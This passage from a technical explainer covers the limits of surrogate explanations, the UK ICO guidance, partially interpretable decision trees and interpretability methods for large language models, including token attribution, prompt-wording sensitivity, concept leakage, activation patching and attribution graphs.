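Rudin thinks people should not use surrogates to justify black boxes in high-stakes decisions. She argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box completely, nobody would need the black box. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and a defendant or judge can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases. In her view, they therefore can't trust the explanation or the black box.

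Her other objection would apply even if the two models always agreed. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Since these features are correlated with race, a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately with a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black. Readers would then see a bias that the model doesn't have, whereas in the bail experiment they missed one that it had. Rudin proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, though she worries that people might misunderstand this term too.

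The claim that a perfect surrogate would make the original unnecessary is reasonable if the surrogate is also readable and needs little compute. The exact trees in the previous section match their networks on every input, but they may have billions of leaves, so they are no use as explanations. In practice, we have to choose between a readable surrogate that is sometimes wrong and an exact copy that nobody can read. This supports Rudin's conclusion that a readable model is preferable where it is accurate enough.

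The 10% of errors may matter less if users know where they occur. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) describe a tool for asking questions about a decision tree, such as what would have to change for an applicant whose income isn't specified. When the tree is a surrogate, they calculate fidelity separately for each leaf. In the bank example, the network refuses 175 of the 200 renters and approves 775 of the 800 homeowners, so fidelity is 87.5% in one leaf and 96.9% in the other. A renter would know that the tree's prediction has a one in eight chance of differing from the network's. But they couldn't tell from this that the network ignores renting, and the tool would still recommend buying a home. State and colleagues accept that the tool's answers apply to the black box only if the surrogate is close enough to it.

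Surrogates are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed on the image instead of the medical content, and says that even an explanation model would have exposed this. If a surrogate had a rule about the word, an engineer could erase the word from some X-rays and run the network again. A change in the predictions would confirm the fault, no matter how many of the surrogate's other rules were wrong. But an auditor who finds no rule about race in a surrogate has learned very little, as the bail experiment showed. To conclude that a model doesn't use race, the auditor has to test the model itself, including its use of features that could stand in for race.

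### What the UK regulator asks for

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), permits surrogates but asks organisations to be open about their limits. The ICO's *Part 2* says the guidance on explaining AI decisions sets out good practice and is not a statutory code. The current version of *Task 3*, which includes a notice about the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, covers the choice of model and the use of "supplementary" explanation tools. These tools include surrogates, which *Annexe 3* says are often decision trees or rule lists.

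The guidance advises organisations to prefer interpretable models when they use social or demographic data. They should use a black box only after thoroughly considering its risks, and only if supplementary tools can explain it well enough for the setting. They should also recognise that these tools won't give a full picture, and make this clear to the staff who use the system and the people affected by its decisions. The ICO warns that relying on the tools too much may be misleading.

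It then suggests fidelity as a primary goal, which is less helpful. The main text describes fidelity as a reliable and accurate approximation of the system's "behaviour", while the checklist describes it as a close approximation of the "logic behind" that behaviour. The misleading bail rules would easily meet the first standard but fail the second. The guidance also recommends tools that show what a person would have to change to get a different decision. An organisation can catch errors like the one about renting by testing those changes on the black box itself.

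### Handing the difficult cases to a black box

A tree can't misrepresent a decision that it makes itself. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) applies this idea by combining a tree with a black box. Some leaves hold a prediction as usual, and the others pass the case to the black box. The tree learns from the true outcomes instead of imitating the black box. If its path shows that an applicant was refused for renting, that was the real reason, and everyone else who reaches that leaf gets the same decision.

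The learning program minimises

$$R + \lambda U$$

where $R$ is the error rate of the combined system, $U$ is the share of cases that go to the black box, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each of them. Suppose 100 loans reach a leaf and 30 of them ended in default. Predicting "repay" for all of them makes 30 errors. If the black box makes 12 errors on the same loans and $\lambda$ is 0.1, passing them on costs 12 + 10 = 22, so the leaf does that. With a $\lambda$ of 0.2, the cost is 12 + 20 = 32, and the leaf predicts "repay" itself. A bank can therefore choose how much accuracy to give up for a larger share of explained decisions.

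Schwartz and colleagues compared three ways to build such a tree. The simplest grows an ordinary CART tree and decides afterwards which leaves should pass cases on. The second takes the black box into account when choosing each question, and the third searches for the best tree. They began with 20 datasets, but the exact search ran out of memory on two. They also set aside three artificial problems on which greedy programs are known to fail, for much the same reason as with the hallway light. There the exact search did better. On the other 15 datasets, the average accuracy in percent was:

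| Minimum share decided by the tree | Ordinary CART, converted | CART that considers the black box | Exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85.35 | 85.15 | 86.08 |
| 50% | 85.14 | 84.62 | 85.36 |
| 75% | 83.93 | 83.01 | 84.13 |

Raising the tree's minimum share from a quarter to three quarters lowered accuracy by only about 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points. The choice of method mattered even less on average, with the methods within 0.60 points of each other on an overall score that combines all levels of coverage. They differed by up to 10.9 points on a few small datasets, but no method was consistently better.

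Schwartz and colleagues prove a limit on how much the simple method can lose when the black box is equally accurate everywhere. Suppose the best tree is wrong on 25% of cases without any help, and passing a case on costs an average of 0.25, including the penalty. The simple method never has to cost more than 0.25 per case. A cleverly designed tree can save the most in leaves where its own prediction is no better than a coin toss, and there passing cases on reduces the cost from 0.5 to 0.25. It can therefore at best halve the total cost, to 0.125. If the ordinary tree is as accurate as possible and has an error rate of $R$, the general limit is

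$$R(1-2R)$$

which is largest at $R = 0.25$, where it equals 12.5 percentage points. For a tree with an error rate of 5%, it is 4.5 points. If the black box is much better in some regions than others, the guarantee weakens and may become useless. On an artificial dataset designed this way, the two methods that considered the black box did outperform the simple one.

The combined approach also works for images if a network first recognises concepts that people have named. Schwartz and colleagues used photographs of 200 bird species with 112 such concepts. In the standard design, a second network with about 60,000 parameters identifies the species from the concepts. They replaced this second network with a tree of depth 8, which can have up to 256 leaves, enough for every species. The tree could pass difficult photographs to a network that worked directly from the pixels. This system was as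 accurate as the standard design when the tree classified 57% of the photographs itself.

For these photographs, a reader can follow the path from the concepts to the species, but not how the first network found the concepts in the pixels. If that network labels a shadow as a black wing, the tree will use the wrong concept. For the other 43%, the path explains only why the photograph went to the black box. A bank or hospital that used this method would have the same problem with the cases it sent to the black box, which may include the unusual ones that people most want explained.

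## What do these methods show about large language models and other networks today?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a list of numbers called its embedding. The network uses these lists to compute a score for every token that could come next. The program picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 predictions, and each one depends on the tokens already produced.

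Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, point out that decision trees work well when someone has defined the features in advance. A prompt (the text that a user gives the model) has no fixed columns and may have ten tokens or 10,000, so a tree has little to split on.

Sensitivity analysis is easier to apply to large language models than decision trees or rule lists are, because it needs only an input to change and an output to measure. But it is harder to choose what to change and what to measure in a language model than in a model that scores loan applications. An analyst can delete a word, replace it or rephrase the whole prompt, and can measure the score of one token or check whether the complete answer is right.

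### Scoring the words of a prompt

The most direct method, occlusion, removes one token at a time and records how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) similarly defines influential tokens as those whose removal would substantially change what the model generates. Occlusion needs one model run per token, so a prompt of 12,000 tokens takes 12,000 runs.

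*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes two alternatives. Input-times-gradient multiplies the numbers in each token's embedding by their derivatives, as it does with pixel values in images, and takes a single backward pass for the whole prompt. LIME fits its local surrogate to copies of the prompt with random groups of tokens masked.

All of these methods have trouble with words that depend on each other. Suppose a model gives the review "The film was not bad" a 70% chance of being positive. Without "not", the chance falls to 5%, so "not" scores 65 points. Without "bad", the text is "The film was not", and the model might give almost any probability, because people seldom write reviews that end that way.

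Deleting words from a prompt can also understate their influence when a model answers in several steps. Asked for the currency of the country where Mozart was born, a model might first write that he was born in Austria and then that the currency is the euro. If the analyst deletes "Mozart" from the prompt but keeps the model's first sentence, "euro" is about as likely as before. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore also scores how much each generated piece influences later ones, and uses these links to trace influence back to the prompt. To test this, it removed prompt sentences, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the original answer became less likely. Adding the links improved five existing methods in all 40 comparisons on two datasets.

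### Testing the scores

As with saliency maps, researchers usually test these scores by checking whether removing or keeping high-scoring words affects the output as it should. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in one such test, which treats each word's score as the probability of keeping that word and then measures how well the model's output is preserved. On long film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while several gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores did better, at 0.132 against at most 0.089 for the gradient methods, apparently because the model had more text to work with.

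Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, which they choose so that every method keeps the same share of words. Suppose two words have scores of 0.81 and 0.09, which average 0.45, and the target share is 60%. Taking square roots gives 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6.

They then tested seven established methods, a new one of their own, and random scores on five datasets with two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. When the test kept high-scoring words, random scores averaged 0.427 with one model and 0.365 with the other, while the best established methods reached 0.505 and 0.467. So the methods' scores contain some information, but most methods beat random scores only when the text kept more than half of its words. When the test removed high-scoring words instead, random scores beat all seven established methods on short sentences from film reviews,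 with both models.

Huang and Chan say they can't tell whether the model needs the surrounding words to do the task at all or the methods rank the top words wrongly. In one of their examples, a negative review contains the phrase "very little positive", and several methods highlight "positive" but may miss the words that reverse it. A list with one score per word can't show that the phrase works as a unit. The test also creates unnatural inputs because it sets the embeddings of removed words to zero.

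Scores are also less reliable when the evidence is spread out. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that every competing method did much worse on film reviews in which many tokens expressed the sentiment. The paper was promoting its own method, but saturation would produce the same result, because if twenty words show that a reviewer liked the film, deleting one of them barely changes the network's output.

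### Explaining real mistakes

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried word scores on mistakes that small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) made on standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and for a better token that would have led back to a correct answer. They then used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the difference between the two tokens' scores among the words of the text. This lets them ask why the model preferred a comma to "and", for example, which is more specific than asking why it wrote a comma.

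In that example, a user asked for a travel plan without commas. The 0.6-billion-parameter model used a comma anyway, and the word "commas" in the instruction had almost no influence against it. In a larger model of the same family, the word counted clearly against the comma. Ignoring relevant words was the most common pattern Tan and colleagues found. They report that masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to make the model drop its wrong choice.

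For most of the analysed mistakes in instruction following, coding and tool use, people could see an apparent reason in the word scores. A substantial share of the maths mistakes remained unexplained. In one, the model had written that $1.0175^{20}$ is about 1.4 and then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. Every relevant word was in the prompt and the error was in the calculation, so word scores couldn't explain it.

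These results cover only about 200 of the 926 mistakes that Tan and colleagues collected, because they found no suitable pair of tokens for the others. Some of those could not be repaired by any single token, such as a bad plan that unfolds over several sentences.

### Changing the wording

Sensitivity analysis can also test whether a model gives the same answer when someone phrases a question differently, which requires no access to the network's internals. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Sclar and colleagues, in which small changes in format changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the median spread over 53 tasks was 6.4 points.

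Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring causes much of the variation in language models' accuracy when their instructions change. They gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across the versions when a program scored it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

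But a stable average, like a mean derivative, can hide changes that cancel out. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 300 questions under all 12 versions. Only 73% of the questions had answers that were consistently right or consistently wrong, and the share was 52% on a set of very hard science questions.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured how wording affects whether models answer individual questions correctly, using more than twenty models. They used language models to reword the questions and check that the meaning stayed the same, and human annotators agreed with about 97–98% of the checks they reviewed. For the median model, whether the answer was right depended on the wording for 55% of questions about common misconceptions, 37% of general knowledge questions, and 20–24% of questions in two maths benchmarks and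 one on tool use.

Answers can vary even when the wording stays the same, because the program usually picks tokens partly at random. To account for this, Faghih and colleagues compared repeated answers to one wording with answers to different wordings. On the questions about misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for different wordings. They found clearly more variation across different wordings in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

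How much this matters depends on how people use the model. If a model answers a question correctly in a share $p$ of wordings, the chances that at least one of five random wordings works, and that all five do, are

$$1-(1-p)^5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p^5$$

Suppose model A answers half of the questions correctly however they are worded and always gets the rest wrong, while model B answers each question correctly in half of its possible wordings. Both average 50%. If each question is asked in five randomly chosen wordings, model A gets all five right for 50% of questions and none right for the rest. Model B gets at least one right for about 97% of questions and all five right for about 3%. Someone who can check the answers and try again would prefer B, while someone who needs the first answer to be dependable would prefer A on the questions it can handle. Among 118 pairs of real models with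 nearly equal averages, ranking by "at least one right" and ranking by "all right" gave opposite orders for about half.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, report a wider range. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of 500 school maths problems in their original wording and 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. Even a fairly reliable model would score low on the last measure, because their benchmarks had about 20 rewordings per problem on average. A model with a 95% chance of success on each of 20 wordings would get all of them right only $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of the time if its errors were independent. Thakur and colleagues also didn't have people check the rewordings, so some may have changed the problem.

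The same change to a prompt can help one model and hurt another. In *PROOF* (2026), a neutral formulation called the concise instruction lowered one model's accuracy by 26.5 points and raised another's by 14.8. A false hint lowered one model's accuracy by 33 points. However, many of the correct answers lost under hints and other misleading prompts were replaced by a wrong answer other than the one suggested, or by no answer. Across the 18 models, strict hint-following occurred in 0.04% to 27.5% of eligible cases. An analyst who records only whether an answer is right can therefore misjudge why it changed.

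Newer models' answers can also depend heavily on the format of the prompt. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered "yes" in 98.7% of cases in one legal task when the prompt included worked examples. With a simpler prompt, it answered "yes" in 45.5%, close to the correct share of about half. Someone who had tried only the first prompt might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

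### Deciding from named concepts

We can also give a tree better features. In a concept bottleneck model, such as the bird classifier in the previous section, a network predicts named concepts and a simple model uses them to make the decision. If the simple model is a tree, an expert who notices a wrongly predicted concept can correct it and run the tree again.

Even an accurate concept prediction may contain more information than the concept's name suggests. Suppose the network gives "black wing" a probability of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both predictions are correct, but a tree that splits at 0.94 can use them to separate the species. Its path would mention only the wing, even though the probabilities might differ because of the beak's shape. Researchers call this leakage. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a concept leaks information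 about the task if its predicted value reveals more about the correct decision than the true concept does.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment based on concepts that doctors read off a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. During training, the network may learn to encode clues about the spread in the number for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that number would then also change the hidden information, and the new recommendation could be wrong for reasons the doctor can't see.

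Parisini and colleagues find that leakage has several causes, including a missing concept, too little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, and a final model too simple for the task. Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 and training the two parts separately prevents the kind of leakage they describe. In the bird example, both probabilities would become 1, so the tree could no longer use the decimals. But *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls rounding an ad hoc restriction. Rounding can also discard useful information, such as the network's uncertainty about a half-hidden wing.

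Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use trees to find where the leakage occurs:

1. They train a tree on the true yes-or-no concepts, so that its questions can't use hidden information.
2. At each leaf, they try to add questions about the predicted probabilities of the concepts already on that path.
3. They keep the same minimum number of cases per leaf, so any new split must come from the probabilities and not from a looser limit on the tree's size.

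The fall in entropy from such a split estimates the leakage. Suppose a leaf holds 50 crows and 50 ravens, all with black wings, so its entropy is 1 bit. A split at a probability of 0.94 puts 40 crows and 10 ravens in one group and 10 crows and 40 ravens in the other. Each group has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the split uses about 0.28 bits of information that "black wing" alone doesn't contain. A reader can see which decisions depend on this extra information, but not whether it comes from the beak, the background or ordinary uncertainty about the wing.

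### Replacing an activation

Researchers can also apply sensitivity analysis inside a network by changing an activation instead of the input. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They then run the Italian prompt again, but replace one activation $a$ with its value from the French run. If $f$ is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", the effect is

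$$E = f(\text{Italy},\, a \leftarrow a_{\text{France}}) - f(\text{Italy})$$

A large effect shows that this activation can move the answer from Rome towards Paris. Testing 10,000 activations this way takes 10,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

$$E \approx (a_{\text{France}} - a_{\text{Italy}})\cdot\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{Italy}}$$

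This is sensitivity analysis with derivatives, and saturation causes the same problem as it does with pixels. Suppose the output is the sigmoid of an activation $a$, and $a$ is −5 for Italy and 5 for France. Replacing the Italy value with the France value raises the output from 0.007 to 0.993. But the slope at −5 is only 0.0066, so multiplying it by the change of 10 gives an estimate of 0.066, about a fifteenth of the true effect. A researcher can use the derivatives to choose which activations to patch, but may then never test one whose effect the derivative underestimates.

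Actual patching avoids this error but can still miss interactions. Suppose two units are each 1 for France and 0 for Italy, and the researcher replaces only one of them:

| How the network uses the units | French value in the Italian run | Italian value in the French run |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough for "Paris" | Output rises from 0 to 1 | Output stays at 1 |
| It needs both for "Paris" | Output stays at 0 | Output falls from 1 to 0 |

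In each row, the unit looks decisive in one direction and irrelevant in the other. The researcher has to try both directions or replace both units together, but with thousands of units, nobody can try every combination.

Patching uses more realistic values than deleting a word or covering part of an image, since the model computed them for a real prompt. Still, putting one French activation among thousands of Italian ones may create a combination that never occurs in normal use. Tan and colleagues add that a good pair of prompts is often hard to construct for real mistakes. When an agent goes wrong in a 12,000-token transcript, there is no obvious matching transcript in which it goes right.

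### Attribution graphs

Even if patching finds an important unit, people may not be able to tell what it represents, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce a layer's computation using many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. People then look at texts that activate a feature and give the feature a name, such as "Texas".

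Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used such features to build attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). For one prompt, they hold fixed the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. With a few other steps also fixed, each feature affects the input to later features in a linear way. The influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

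where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the input to $t$ with respect to it. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, together with features for capitals, to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment supports the graph better than the derivatives alone, because it changed the original model's answer.

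Because the links are linear, the contributions to a feature's input add up exactly, without the distortion from saturation. But this holds only while the parts treated as fixed don't change. The graph describes one prompt and doesn't explain why the attention weights had the values they did.

It also includes error terms for what the transcoder fails to reproduce. Without them, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original for about half of the prompts in a varied set. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and wrote that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they thought the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

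Transcoder graphs also take a lot of computation and expert work. They usually cover only short prompts, and each model needs its own transcoder. Tan and colleagues instead built graphs from relevance scores for whole tokens at each layer, which let them analyse much longer texts. In one case, a model repeated a request and should then have written an opening bracket, but it wrote "First", the word that begins the next sentence of the prompt. The scores for the words alone didn't explain this. In the graph, the bracket's influence overtook that of "First" in layer 16 but fell behind again in later layers. This shows where the error arose but not what the later layers computed.

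### Trees with learned features

Learned features might also help with the problems trees have with text. A feature for refund requests could be active for both "reimburse me" and "I want my money back", wherever the words appear. A tree could then test that one feature instead of checking for many phrases. If only a few such features determine whether the network classifies an email as a complaint, a short tree could approximate that decision well.

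But better features don't guarantee a small tree. If a model adds up weak evidence from 21 features, an exact tree may need as many leaves as it did for the majority vote, even if every feature has a clear name. The names are also guesses based on examples. A feature called "refund request" may also respond to anger, and the tree's path would then be misleading in the same way as the path for the crow and the raven. Ragkousis and Parbhoo could measure leakage because people had labelled the true concepts, but nobody has such labels for the millions of features in a large transcoder. A researcher can still test the "refund request" feature on polite refund requests and on angry emails with no refund request.
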